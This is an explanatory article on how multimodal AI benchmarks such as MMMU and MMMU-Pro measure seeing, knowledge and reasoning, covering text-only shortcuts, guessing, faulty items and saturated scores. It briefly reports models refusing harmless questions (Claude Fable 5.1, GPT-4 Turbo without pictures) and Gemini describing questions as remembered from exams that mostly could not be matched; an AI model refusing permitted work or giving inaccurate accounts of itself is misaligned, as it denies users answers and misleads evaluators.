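Many of the perception errors were simple. In an accounting question, GPT-4V used the right method to calculate a company's retained earnings but took $6,000 from the wrong row of the table instead of the correct $4,200. On a supply and demand graph, it read the interest rate at the intersection as 9% instead of 8%.

One of GPT-4V's knowledge errors was on a question about where Velázquez's painting *Las Meninas* originally hung. It recognised the painting but answered the Prado Museum instead of the king's study. One of its reasoning errors was on a genetics question about what would happen if a mouse had a "head" gene in place of a "tail" gene. It correctly worked out that head structures would grow at the tail end, but then concluded that the mouse would have no head and two tails.

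Perception was the most common cause of error, but only narrowly. With 150 errors, each of the three large shares could easily be off by seven or eight points, so another sample might have put knowledge or reasoning first. The ranking also depends on how the researchers classified errors. If GPT-4V saw the double circle in a computer science diagram but didn't know that it marks an "accept state", they counted this as a lack of knowledge. Someone who regards reading such a diagram as part of expert perception would count errors like this one as perception errors, making that share much larger. Conversely, the researchers counted a dispute over how to interpret the cartoon as a perception error. The paper doesn't report inter-annotator agreement, so we can't tell how often a second person would have chosen the same cause.

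### Ninety students

The human baseline comes from 90 college seniors, three for each of the 30 subjects. Each student answered the 30 validation questions in their own subject and could use their textbooks but not search the internet. The overall scores were 76.2% for the "worst" experts, 82.6% for the "medium" and 88.6% for the "best".

These figures appear to combine the lowest, middle and highest scorer in each subject. If so, the 88.6% is not the score of any one person, or even of a group of unusually able people. A student who knows 82.6% of a subject will typically score about seven points above or below that on a 30-question test, depending on which questions come up. If all three students in every subject had been equally good, the best of each three would still have averaged about 88% and the worst about 77%, very close to the reported figures, so the middle figure is the most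 informative of the three. This estimate treats all questions as equally hard, which somewhat overstates the role of luck.

Since the students answered only validation questions, the fair comparison is with GPT-4V's validation score, 56.8%. The gap varied widely by discipline. In the humanities and social sciences, GPT-4V scored 72.5% and the "worst" students 74.2%. In engineering, the figures were 36.7% and 74.3%.

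The students had their textbooks and the model did not, which favours the students, but each student faced only one subject while GPT-4V faced all 30. The researchers call the students "experts", but a final-year medical or engineering student has less training and experience than a practising radiologist or engineer. Yue and colleagues warned that they could not convert an MMMU score into a percentile of skilled adults. They argued that any expert-level AI should do well on MMMU, but that a high score is not enough to show that a system is an expert.

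## How much of the score depends on the picture?

The most direct way to check whether a benchmark needs its pictures is a text-only test, which gives a model only the questions and answer options. If its accuracy is still far above chance, the model could earn part of its normal score without using the pictures.

A model may be able to answer an item without its picture for two reasons. The wording may leave only one plausible answer, as in "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?", or the item may ask for a fact the model already knows, as in "What is the capital of Nebraska?" In *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) used these two questions, both from real benchmarks, to show how little vision some items require. They suggested asking for the capital of the highlighted area instead, so that the Nebraska question would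 depend on its picture.

### Six benchmarks without their pictures

Chen and colleagues gave 22 language models the questions from six benchmarks, including ScienceQA, MMMU, MMBench and SEED-Bench, without the pictures. Google's Gemini Pro scored 42.9% on MMMU, where random guessing scored 22.1%, and 68.9% on ScienceQA. The paper lists the chance level for ScienceQA as 24.2%, but Lu and colleagues had measured it at about 40%. If chance is 40%, a model would score 68.9% by answering about 48% of the questions correctly and guessing at random on the rest.

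The researchers then took eight of the stronger language models and counted the items that at least six of them got right without the picture. These made up 57.2% of ScienceQA and 46.2% of AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams. Luck explains little of this, because if all eight models guessed at random, at least six would be right on only about one four-option item in 240 and one two-option item in seven.

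Text-only scores can also be too low, because some models decline to answer a question about a picture they don't have. Without the pictures, GPT-4 Turbo scored 10.1% on SEED-Bench, below the chance level of 24.3%. When the prompt began with two solved examples, which make refusals rarer, it scored 26.8%.

Chen and colleagues also suspected that some vision-language models had been trained on test items. To check, they compared each model, without pictures, to the language model it was built on. Sphinx-X-MoE scored 44.8% on MMMU with pictures and still scored 43.6% without them, while its language model scored 25.7%. The researchers took such gaps, here 17.9 points, as a sign of leaked test items. But the language model scored 35.1% when given two solved examples first, so about half of the gap may come from Sphinx having learned how to answer this type of question.

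To build a test without these problems, they pooled 22,401 items from the six benchmarks and dropped every item that more than two of the eight language models got right. Three experts then chose 1,500 of the remaining 11,607 items, checking that each one needed its picture. The resulting benchmark is called MMStar. GPT-4V scored 57.1% on it, the best result among the vision-language models of early 2024. The 22 language models did little or no better than chance, which was 24.6%. Eight of them had done the filtering and so were bound to score badly, but the best of the other 14 reached only 26.4%.

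Chen and colleagues also measured how much pictures added to the scores of 16 vision-language models. The average gain was 33.7 points on SEED-Bench, 10.0 on ScienceQA and 5.8 on MMMU. A small gain can mean that the items don't need their pictures, or that the models are too weak to use them. Both were probably true of MMMU, because most of these models could barely read a college-level diagram.

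### How MMMU became MMMU-Pro

*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), by the team that created MMMU, describes two MMMU questions that the language model Llama 3 70B answered without the picture. One shows a cartoon in which a standing figure represents the Grange, and asks which group supported the Grange most strongly. Llama identified the Grange as a 19th-century farmers' organisation and chose "Western farmers". The other shows a virus infecting a bacterium and asks for the names of the five stages labelled A to E. Only one of the four options lists the stages in their standard order, and Llama picked it after replying that it could not see the image.

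The researchers changed MMMU in three steps. First, they filtered out questions that language models could answer without the picture. Four models answered each question ten times, and a model counted as able to answer if it was right more than five times. The researchers removed any question that at least three of the four could answer, then sampled 1,800 of the rest, 60 for each of MMMU's 30 subjects. The filter is fairly lenient, since a question that two of the models got right every time could stay.

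Next, they raised the number of options per question from four to as many as ten. GPT-4o wrote the new distractors, Claude 3.5 screened them, and people reviewed them in two rounds. The reviewers also removed 70 questions that had no clear connection to their pictures, which left 1,730.

Finally, annotators displayed each question on a simulated screen with its options and picture, and took a screenshot or a photograph. They varied the backgrounds, fonts and text sizes. The model receives only this image and has to read the question from it. A model's MMMU-Pro score is the average of its scores on the ten-option version and the screenshot version.

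Every model the researchers tested scored lower on MMMU-Pro than on MMMU's validation items, with drops ranging from 16.8 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 26.9 points for VILA-1.5-40B. They concluded that MMMU-Pro reduces the shortcuts and guessing that MMMU allowed.

But part of the drop occurs because guessing earns less with ten options than with four. The researchers also tested the filtered questions with their original options, so the effects can be separated. The last column of this table gives GPT-4o's scores after the usual correction for guessing.

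| Version | Chance level | GPT-4o's score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU, validation items | 22.1% | 69.1% | 60.3% |
| Filtered, original options | 24.9% | 64.7% | 53.0% |
| Filtered, up to ten options | 12.8% | 54.0% | 47.2% |
| Question inside the image | 12.4% | 49.7% | 42.6% |

GPT-4o lost 10.7 points when the researchers added options, more than in the other two steps combined. But adding options also lowered the chance level from 24.9% to 12.8%. (It didn't fall to 10% because some items have fewer than ten options.) If GPT-4o knew 53.0% of the answers and guessed blindly on the rest, the extra options would lower its score by 5.7 points, to 59.0%. The other 5.0 points of the loss probably come mostly from GPT-4o being able to rule out some of the original distractors but fewer of the new ones. Some new distractors may also be defensible answers, in which case GPT-4o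 could lose points for reasonable choices.

Adding answer options makes guesses less likely to be right, which explains a larger share of the drop for weak models because they guess more. LLaVA-NeXT-7B lost 14.3 points when the options were added, and fewer correct guesses account for about three quarters of that.

After correction for chance, filtering caused the largest drop, 7.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the extra options and 4.6 for the screenshots. The filtered and validation sets contain different questions, so two or three of those points could be luck. Still, the filter appears to have removed many questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. The raw scores understate this effect because the chance level rose slightly.

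Moving the question into the image tests a different skill, which is how well a model handles text and figures in the same image. A model now needs the image to see the question, but it can still ignore the figures. For example, it can read "What is the capital of Nebraska?" from a screenshot and answer without using the map beside it. With the question in the image, LLaVA-OneVision-72B's score fell from 38.0% to 24.0%, while InternVL2-Llama3-76B's fell only from 41.9% to 38.0%, although the two models transcribed the text about equally well.

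MMMU-Pro's human baseline is an estimate, because nobody took the new test. The researchers reused the answers of the 90 students who had taken MMMU. Where a student had not written out a solution, they replaced the answer with a random choice from the longer list of options. This gave 80.8% for the middle group, and they assumed that people would do equally well with screenshots.

### Patterns that a model can learn

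A text-only test shows which questions a model can already answer without the pictures, but not which ones it could learn to answer by practising on similar questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, proposed that designers check for this before they release a benchmark. They divided a test into five parts, trained a small language model (Qwen2-7B) on the text and answer keys of four, and had it answer the fifth. They repeated this for each part, so the model answered every question after training only on the other parts. If training raises the score, the questions contain patterns that let a model answer without the pictures.

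The method revealed large effects in two tests generated from templates. On VSI-Bench, which has questions about the layout of rooms shown in videos, the language model's score rose from 24.7% to 42.7%. On CV-Bench, it rose from 47.3% to 60.3%. The patterns were easy to find. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase is never the closer one in the 42 that include it.

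Such patterns matter because developers often train models on questions generated from the same templates. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions like those in VSI-Bench. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, so it could have made nearly all of that gain without using the videos. ScienceQA may have the same problem because it repeats many questions.

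MMMU gave the opposite result. Training on its other questions barely changed the language model's score, from 34.2% to 33.6%. These scores average the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Its plain accuracy rose by 5.4 points, about as much as on MMStar. Yet GPT-4o, with no special training, answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice validation items correctly without the pictures. Brown and colleagues concluded that success without pictures on MMMU comes mostly from what models already know, not from patterns in the test.

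They also removed the 100 MMMU questions on which training had helped the language model most. If those had been the questions that could be answered without the pictures, removing them should have widened the gap between scores with and without pictures. For one vision-language model, the gap grew from 6.7 to 7.5 points, which was within the range produced by removing questions at random. A stronger language model might find patterns that this one missed, so the researchers treat their result as a lower limit.

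### An audit of 18 benchmarks

*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger audit, covering 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks. Five small models from different companies, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered every item eight times without its picture. The researchers removed an item if more than half of these 40 answers were correct, or more than 80% for yes/no questions. This removed 9,465 items, or 40.7% of the total.

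AI2D had the highest average text-only accuracy, 66.7%, and MMMU's was 51.2%. These averages include lucky guesses, so they overstate how many questions models could answer without the pictures. After correction for guessing, MMMU's average corresponds to knowing a little over a third of the answers.

Only 15.7% of MMMU's items were kept in the final benchmark, MMGist, which has 7,262 items. The other 84.3% may include items that need their pictures, because two later filters also removed items that nearly all models solved and items with faults. At the other extreme, 96.0% of the items in ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles, passed all three filters.

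The audit used small, cheap models, and they still did far better without pictures than the best language model of 2023:

| Tested on MMMU without pictures | Source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | original MMMU paper, test items | 33.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Chen and colleagues, validation items | 41.2% |
| GPT-4V, pictures removed | Chen and colleagues, validation items | 45.1% |
| GPT-4o | Brown and colleagues, multiple-choice validation items | 52.3% |
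| Five small models of 2025 and 2026, average | Yuan and colleagues | 51.2% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since the items and prompts differ. Part of the rise may come from fewer refusals, or from MMMU questions that were in the training data. But language models have also learned more, so a filter that relies on them gets out of date. The 2024 language models used to screen MMMU-Pro very likely let through questions that a current model could answer without the image.

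### What people can answer with half of an item

These audits all used models to decide whether an item needs its picture. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked people instead. They first had three annotators answer each complete item from ScienceQA, MMMU and SEED-Bench, then took 1,000 items per benchmark from those that most of the annotators answered correctly.

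For each of these items, five annotators then saw the question and options without the picture, and five saw the picture and options without the question. No annotator saw the same item both ways, and none could look anything up. If at least three of the five were right, the researchers counted that half of the item as sufficient. This produced four labels:

| Label | Picture and options are enough | Question and options are enough |
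|---|---|---|
| Redundant | yes | yes |
| Visual-dominant | yes | no |
| Textual-dominant | no | yes |
| Synergistic | no | no |

One ScienceQA item asks for the capital of Wyoming, offers Phoenix, Baton Rouge, Honolulu and Cheyenne as options, and includes a map with Wyoming in dark green. The item is redundant because the question and the map both identify the state. Anyone who knows the capital can answer without the map, and someone who sees only the map and the options can work out what the question must be.

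An MMMU item about a rose bud is redundant for a different reason, because its picture and text contain different clues and either is enough to answer it. The question is which pest is damaging the bud, and the options are mites, leafhoppers, aphids and psyllids. The photograph shows a dense cluster of small insects, which is typical of aphids. Someone who knows something about gardening would choose aphids even without the photograph, because they are the pest most closely associated with roses.

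One of the textual-dominant items, from SEED-Bench, asks for the color of a sidewalk. The options are blue, green, gray and brown, and most people would say gray without looking at the photograph. Annotators who saw only the photograph could see several of these colors but couldn't tell which object the question was about.

Synergistic items come closest to what a test of picture understanding should contain. One MMMU item shows a graph of a nerve cell's voltage with numbered points and asks which of them represent the resting potential, the cell's voltage when it is inactive. Answering it requires both the graph and the question, because the graph could prompt many questions and the question doesn't say where the numbers are.

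Some of the labels rest on lucky guesses by the annotators. If five people guess among four options, at least three will be right about 10% of the time. With two options, that happens half of the time. This matters most for ScienceQA, where two-option items are common. One of them asks whether a black rockfish or a sea otter contains matter that was once part of phytoplankton, which are microscopic algae. Zhang and colleagues label it textual-dominant because they consider the rockfish the more natural choice. But sea otters eat clams, which feed on phytoplankton, so the annotators may just have guessed correctly.

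Annotators also agreed with each other less when the picture or the question was missing. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.76 for complete items, 0.63 without the picture and 0.56 without the question. The researchers acknowledge that what people can answer without the picture also depends on what they know. A biochemist and a historian, for example, would label many MMMU items differently.

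The study mainly aimed to test ways of predicting the labels automatically. A simple method based on how models' accuracy changes without the picture or the question matched the human label for only 41.5% of items, compared with 25% for random labels. The researchers' own method, which also estimates how the relevant information is divided between picture and text, matched 61.3%. So models can often answer items without the picture that people can't, and vice versa.

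### Turning the gap into a share

Comparing scores with and without pictures gives a rough estimate of how much the pictures contribute. *VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading commercial models on 2,548 Vietnamese exam questions. The models averaged about 72.7% with the pictures and 51.5% without them, while random guessing would score 25.9%.

1. With the pictures, the models scored 72.7 − 25.9 = 46.8 points above chance.
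2. When they lost the pictures, their scores fell by 72.7 − 51.5 = 21.2 points.
3. The pictures therefore account for 21.2/46.8, or about 45%, of the above-chance score.

The same calculation for GPT-4V, using the scores that Chen and colleagues measured in 2024, gives about 27% for MMMU and about 32% for ScienceQA (with chance at 40%).

The share depends on the model as well as the test. A model that knows more can answer more questions without the pictures, so its share is lower even if its vision is just as good. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest of the five models on VMMU, scored 87.9% with the pictures and 64.0% without them, a share of only 39%.

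A share of 45% means that 45% of the score depends on having the pictures, but the models may have used the pictures for some of the other 55% too. A model may know the capital of Wyoming and also recognise Wyoming on the map, in which case it would answer correctly without the map.

Dang and colleagues found more direct evidence that models sometimes keep the answer they would give without the picture. When the five models got an item wrong with the picture, 42% of the time they had given the same wrong answer without it. With four options, unrelated answers would match about a quarter of the time, so in many of these cases the picture apparently had no effect on the answer.

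### Is recalling the answer a fault?

Some would not fault a benchmark for questions that can be answered without the picture. MMMU's designers wanted to test expertise, and much of expertise is knowledge. A doctor who reads that a baby was born late will suspect meconium aspiration before looking at the X-ray, and that is a legitimate inference. Brown and colleagues' finding supports this view. They traced most of the success without pictures on MMMU to general knowledge and little of it to quirks of the test.

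VMMU also offers some support. Dang and colleagues sorted the answers that two of the models they tested gave without pictures, and found that 63% of one model's answers and 78% of the other's relied on subject knowledge or on ruling out options, as a student's might. Gemini 3 Pro's responses described 253 of the questions as remembered from old exams, but the researchers could match only 56 of these to a real exam. Removing those 56 changed the models' average score by less than a tenth of a point.

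This defence works if the score is meant to show what a model knows about medicine or history, but not if it is meant to show that the model can read an X-ray. The doctor's first guess is useful because the X-ray can overturn it, and an item whose text already points to the correct answer never tests whether the model would notice a scan that didn't fit. A text-only exam could also measure knowledge and would be cheaper to build.

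A more practical defence is that the unfiltered benchmarks still rank models in the right order. Yuan and colleagues tested 27 vision-language models on all 23,250 items and on the 7,262 that passed their filters. The average score fell by 20.3 points overall, and from 72.9% to 40.3% on the items from MMMU and MMMU-Pro. But the two rankings were almost identical, with the same top three models and a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means exactly the same order.

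The high correlation is partly to be expected, because the filtered items are part of the full pool and the two rankings share almost a third of their data. The models also ranged from small ones that run on a single graphics card to the leading commercial systems, and they scored between 39.7% and 77.3% on the full pool. Almost any sensible test would put models that far apart in roughly the same order. The filters did change the order of models with similar scores. GPT-5 fell from fifth place to eighth, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 18th to 22nd.

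The filters also separated the models less than the paper's headline figure suggests. Yuan and colleagues report that MMGist distinguishes models 78% better, but to measure this they divided the spread of the scores by the average score, which had dropped by a third. The gap between the top five and the bottom five models grew from 26.9 to 32.3 points, an increase of about 20%.

A stable ranking also doesn't show that a test measures vision. Companies that build strong language models tend to build strong vision-language models as well, so a test that mostly rewarded knowledge could rank models in nearly the same order as one that required close attention to the image. The unfiltered benchmarks work well enough for choosing between a weak model and a strong one, but the 20-point drop matters more than the stable ranking when deciding whether to trust a model to read a chart or a scan.

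## What do scores near 90% say about seeing, knowing and reasoning?

The best vision-language models now answer about nine in ten MMMU-Pro questions correctly. On the *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon score 89% and Gemini 4 Argon scores 88%. Vals AI, another testing company, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first at 90.64% on September 1, 2026. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because it considers the test saturated.

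Vals AI describes its test as both MMMU and MMMU-Pro, but the results are from MMMU-Pro. Fable 5.1's score works out to 1,568 correct answers out of 1,730, the number of questions in MMMU-Pro. Vals AI gave four options per question instead of up to ten, which fits GPT-4o's score of 64.0% on its test. Yue and colleagues measured 64.7% for GPT-4o with the original options and 54.0% with the longer lists. EvalScope, a testing tool, offers both formats and the screenshot version, so readers have to check which one a score refers to.

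With four options, random guessing scores 24.9%, so a score of 90.64% corresponds to knowing about 87.5% of the answers and guessing the rest. A score of 89% with up to ten options would correspond to almost the same share of known answers, because guesses are right less often.

### Have models passed the human experts?

The 88.6% score for the best human experts comes from college students who took the original MMMU with their textbooks, and nobody has tested people on MMMU-Pro. Vals AI compares models' MMMU-Pro scores with that figure and concludes that the leading models have slightly surpassed the best human experts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, makes the same comparison. Its MMMU chart shows Gemini 3.1 Pro at 88.2%, just below the human line, but that is the model's MMMU-Pro score, taken from Vals AI.

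The mismatch probably makes the models look worse than they are, because MMMU-Pro is the harder test. Yue and colleagues estimated that the middle group of students would score 80.8% on its ten-option version, and the 88.6% is partly due to luck. Models had passed the middle group's 82.6% on the original test by late 2025, when GPT-5.1 scored 83.2% in Vals AI's testing.

The order at the top of the table means little. Twelve models from five companies scored between 88.0% and 90.7%, and Vals AI estimates that luck alone moves a score by about one point. Fable 5.1 leads second-place Claude Opus 5 by 13 questions. GLM-5.3 Flash, which costs less than a sixtieth as much to use as Fable 5.1, still scored 86.0%.

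A score near the bottom can reflect the test's settings rather than the model's ability. Qwen 3.5 Plus got 22.8%, which is worse than random guessing, while the smaller Qwen 3.5 Flash got 81.9%. Qwen 3.5 Plus used an average of 7,550 tokens (pieces of text) per question, and Vals AI cut answers off at 8,192 tokens by default, so many of its answers probably ended before it had chosen an option.

### What is in the missing ten points

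Saturation affects far more than MMMU-Pro. Yuan and colleagues gave the 23,250 items in their audit to 12 vision-language models, from small models to five companies' flagships. On 49.7% of the items, the models' average accuracy was above 90%. These items cost money to run but hardly separate the models, so most of the difference between two scores comes from the other half. Saturation also varies by benchmark. Among the items that needed their pictures, the researchers removed 74.1% of those in CountBench, a test of counting objects, because nearly every model solved them, but removed none of ZeroBench's visual puzzles on those grounds.

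Some of the items that models still miss are faulty. All 12 models were marked wrong on the same 695 items, and people who checked these found defects in 27.8% of them, or about 193. Some had the wrong answer in the key, others had more than one defensible answer, and in others the scoring program rejected correct answers that were rounded or worded differently.

To find more such items, Yuan and colleagues used simple rules to flag items, such as those where most models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. Five models then judged each flagged item, saw one another's verdicts and judged it again. If at least three called an item faulty, human experts decided whether to remove it. This process removed 1,569 of the 8,831 items that had survived the earlier filters, or nearly 18%. Some faulty items probably remain, because the experts never saw those that the models had missed. The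 five judges were also among the 27 models that the researchers later ranked, which may have tilted the final set slightly in those models' favour.

Faulty test items account for a larger share of a model's errors as its score rises. An earlier audit of ten well-known machine learning test sets, which Yuan and colleagues cite, found that an average of 3.3% of the labels were wrong. At that rate, a model that answered every question correctly would score 96.7%. Faulty items would then cause about 7% of the errors for a model that scored 56%, as GPT-4V did on MMMU, and a third for one that scored 90%.

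Models may also have seen the answers. The MMMU-Pro dataset on Hugging Face includes the answer key, which Vals AI used to do its own grading, so anyone collecting training data can get it too. The reported but unconfirmed release of MMMU's original test answers in February 2026 could explain only a small part of current scores, because Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, already had 87.5% on MMMU-Pro. An unusually high score on items with wrong keys would be one sign of leaked answers, since a model that worked out the correct answers would be marked wrong on those items.

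The multiple-choice format also helps models, even after the correction for blind guessing. *DatBench* (2026), from the company DatologyAI, removed the answer options from questions in AI2D, the set of school science diagrams. The average score of 27 small vision-language models fell from 77.6% to 40.5%. The models at the top of the MMMU-Pro table are much stronger and would very likely lose less, but people who use a model to read a diagram don't usually supply four possible answers.

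### Seven categories of questions

A single score also combines very different skills. Yuan and colleagues sorted the 7,262 items that passed their filters into seven categories by source benchmark. They tested 27 models on these items and ran five of the models at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers.

| Category | Drawn from | Average of 27 models | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Points gained from low to high effort |
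|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual logic | LogicVista, ZeroBench | 22.5% | 40.4% | 4.0 |
| Medical | SLAKE, MedXpertQA | 32.1% | 58.0% | 1.2 |
| Maths and science | MathVista, MathVision, DynaMath, MME-SCI | 36.8% | 61.2% | 10.2 |
| Expert knowledge | MMMU, MMMU-Pro | 40.3% | 70.2% | 6.2 |
| Visual perception | BLINK, HallusionBench, RealWorldQA | 52.4% | 75.4% | 1.5 |
| Diagrams and text in images | AI2D, OCRBench | 56.4% | 82.3% | 1.9 |
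| Spatial understanding | EmbSpatialBench, CountBench | 60.4% | 79.7% | 2.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score of the 27 models. It scored 88.2% on MMMU-Pro at Vals AI but only 70.2% on the MMMU and MMMU-Pro items left after filtering. The filters kept only items that need their pictures and that some models still get wrong, which explains most of the difference.

The categories can't be used to rank how good models are at each skill, because the filters removed whatever nearly all models could do and left a harder set in every category. The grouping is also rough. If a model gets an accounting question wrong by misreading a table, the question still counts as expert knowledge because it comes from MMMU.

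The difference between open and commercial models is more informative, because both answered the same questions. Open models with more than 10 billion parameters came within four points of the commercial ones on diagrams and within three on spatial understanding, but trailed by 16.5 points on expert knowledge and 10.0 on medical questions. The commercial models therefore lead mostly in what they know and how they combine it with the picture, and much less in reading the picture.

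Yuan and colleagues also classified 41.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors as failures of reasoning, meaning that the model saw the picture correctly but drew a wrong conclusion from it. Perception accounted for 22.8%, lack of knowledge for 17.9%, misunderstood questions for 10.3% and miscalculation for 7.5%. In 2023, perception caused the largest share of GPT-4V's errors on MMMU, at 35%, followed by lack of knowledge and then reasoning.

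The share of each kind of error depends on the questions as much as on the model. A test with many maths problems and logic puzzles gives a model many chances to reason badly, and MMGist has four maths and science benchmarks. A large share of reasoning errors is therefore not enough to show that models have largely learned to see and now mainly need to reason better.

The effect of reasoning effort also casts some doubt on that conclusion. If poor reasoning were the main problem, more reasoning effort should help a good deal. It added 10.2 points on maths and science, where a longer calculation is often all that is missing. On visual logic, where models do worst, it added 4.0 points and left the five models at 31.2%. Some of the visual logic errors counted as bad reasoning may have begun with a misread picture. A model that misplaces one line in a puzzle can reason carefully from that point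 and still be wrong, and a reader of its explanation may blame the logic.

### Why thinking longer barely helps perception

High effort raised scores by two points or less on the three categories closest to plain seeing (perception, diagrams and spatial understanding). Yuan and colleagues suggest that the quality of the visual encoding limits these scores. This fits the design of most vision-language models, in which a thin line or half-hidden object lost by the vision encoder never reaches the language model, so further thinking cannot recover it. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, for example by changing the encoder.

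Other studies have found the same pattern. *BEAR-Bench* (2026) uses multi-step questions about dense pages from scientific and business documents, and labels each question with the number of reasoning steps it requires. The accuracy of three leading commercial models did not fall steadily as the number of steps rose, so the researchers suspect that these models have more trouble reading the page than reasoning about it. Older open models did get worse on questions with seven steps or more. *DatBench* reports that longer reasoning can lower scores on perception tasks.

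*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a test from Google researchers that deliberately asks easy questions. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high increased its score on maths and rule-following tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on vision tasks only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

### Tests of plain seeing

Researchers have built separate tests for questions that people can answer by looking. BLINK (2024) was an early one. According to *ESC* (2026), it has 14 kinds of multiple-choice task, each with one to four images. The tasks include judging which of two points is closer to the camera, matching the same point across two photographs and fitting a jigsaw piece into place. According to the BLINK paper's subtitle, models "can see but not perceive". Larger suites such as MMGist still include BLINK. The best score in MMGist's perception category, which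 includes BLINK and two other benchmarks, is 75.4%.

A larger model is not always better at these tasks. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) lists cases where a larger model did worse than a smaller one on some subtask. It lists 48 such cases for BLINK but only eight for AI2D and two for MathVista, a maths benchmark. Many of the BLINK differences are small, and with about 130 questions in a subtask, luck can easily produce a four-point gap. The largest difference is 22.7 points on detecting faked images, where one 30-billion-parameter model scored below four smaller ones. That looks more like a quirk of that model than a general rule.

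ZeroBench, from 2025, collects puzzles meant to be impossible for the models of its time. It is part of MMGist's visual logic category, where the best model scored 40.4%. ZeroBench's puzzles require both careful looking and many steps of reasoning, so a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model misread the image or made a mistake in its reasoning.

*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, September 2026) used 55 existing benchmarks to compare six leading models with people on a wide range of visual tasks. GPT-6 Astra was the strongest model overall.

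| Task | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising what is shown | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 96.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Reading text | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 |
| Maths with pictures | 92.5 | 78.7 |
| Medical understanding | 86.0 | 45.5 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 |

The human figures come from the original benchmarks, which tested different groups of people, so each row is a separate comparison. Still, the model beats people mostly on tasks where training on text or formal problem solving helps. It trails them most on recognition, counting and especially microscope images, where it could often find a cell nucleus but not identify its type. MMMU's breast MRI question was meant to test this kind of expert perception, which a high score on medical questions evidently doesn't guarantee.

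How bad a weakness looks depends heavily on how the test-makers chose the questions. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 2,876 short-answer questions, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. Three people had to answer each question correctly, and the answer had to be visible in the picture and impossible to guess from the text. GPT-6 Astra did best of eight models with 65.6%, even though a model got credit if any of its three tries was right. Its counting score was 27.5%, also the highest of the eight, whereas Rasheed and colleagues measured 82.7% for the same model on the same skill.

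The two results don't contradict each other. Su and colleagues checked that people could answer the questions, then removed those that models already answered reliably. Their 27.5% therefore applies to counting problems that models tend to fail, and doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra miscounts three times out of four in general. The test does show that ordinary people count correctly in many pictures where the best models don't.

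*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found an even wider gap on tasks that require going over an image piece by piece, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. GPT-5.5 answered nine of 85 questions correctly, the best result among six models, while three people averaged 96.1%. The study did not include any GPT-6 model, and newer models may do much better. Models also trail people at reading analog clocks. According to Stanford HAI, the best model in its 2026 report read them correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

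### Right once, or right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* also tests consistency. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants that change the names, objects or layout. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front are not steaming. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. About 58% of the questions include a picture. A question qualified only if at least one of several leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Kelly and colleagues have published only about a fifth of the questions, which limits the risk that later models train on the rest.

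The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Four people had answered each original question using only pen and paper, and on the questions that were kept, the average person was right 90.8% of the time. By the usual measure, the best models do better than the average individual.

Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four members of a family correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers. The five best models averaged 85.8%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%. A model that scored 97.8% on a single try would do this only about 70% of the time if its errors were spread randomly over the questions. GPT-6.2 Astra did better because it nearly always failed the same few questions. No one measured how consistent people are across the variants, so the 85.8% cannot be compared with human performance.

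Four models appear both here and in Vals AI's MMMU-Pro table, which makes it possible to compare an exam with a test of easy questions:

| Model | MMMU-Pro (Vals AI) | First Exam, one try | First Exam, all 16 answers | Vision tasks only, all 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.6% | 85.7% | 49.7% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.1% | 87.1% | 56.8% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 88.4% | 83.8% | 44.7% | 29.2% |
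| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.6% | 68.7% | 18.6% | 4.1% |

Claude Fable 5.1, first on MMMU-Pro, came 14th out of 18 on *Humanity's First Exam*. It declined to answer some harmless questions, but this lowered its score by only 4.5 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is seven points behind Fable 5.1 on MMMU-Pro and 31 behind on the strict measure. The questions targeted weaknesses of earlier models from the same companies, so these four may have scored lower than they would on a random set of easy questions. Even so, a model can score near 90% on MMMU-Pro and still fail most families of simple vision questions at least once in 16 answers.

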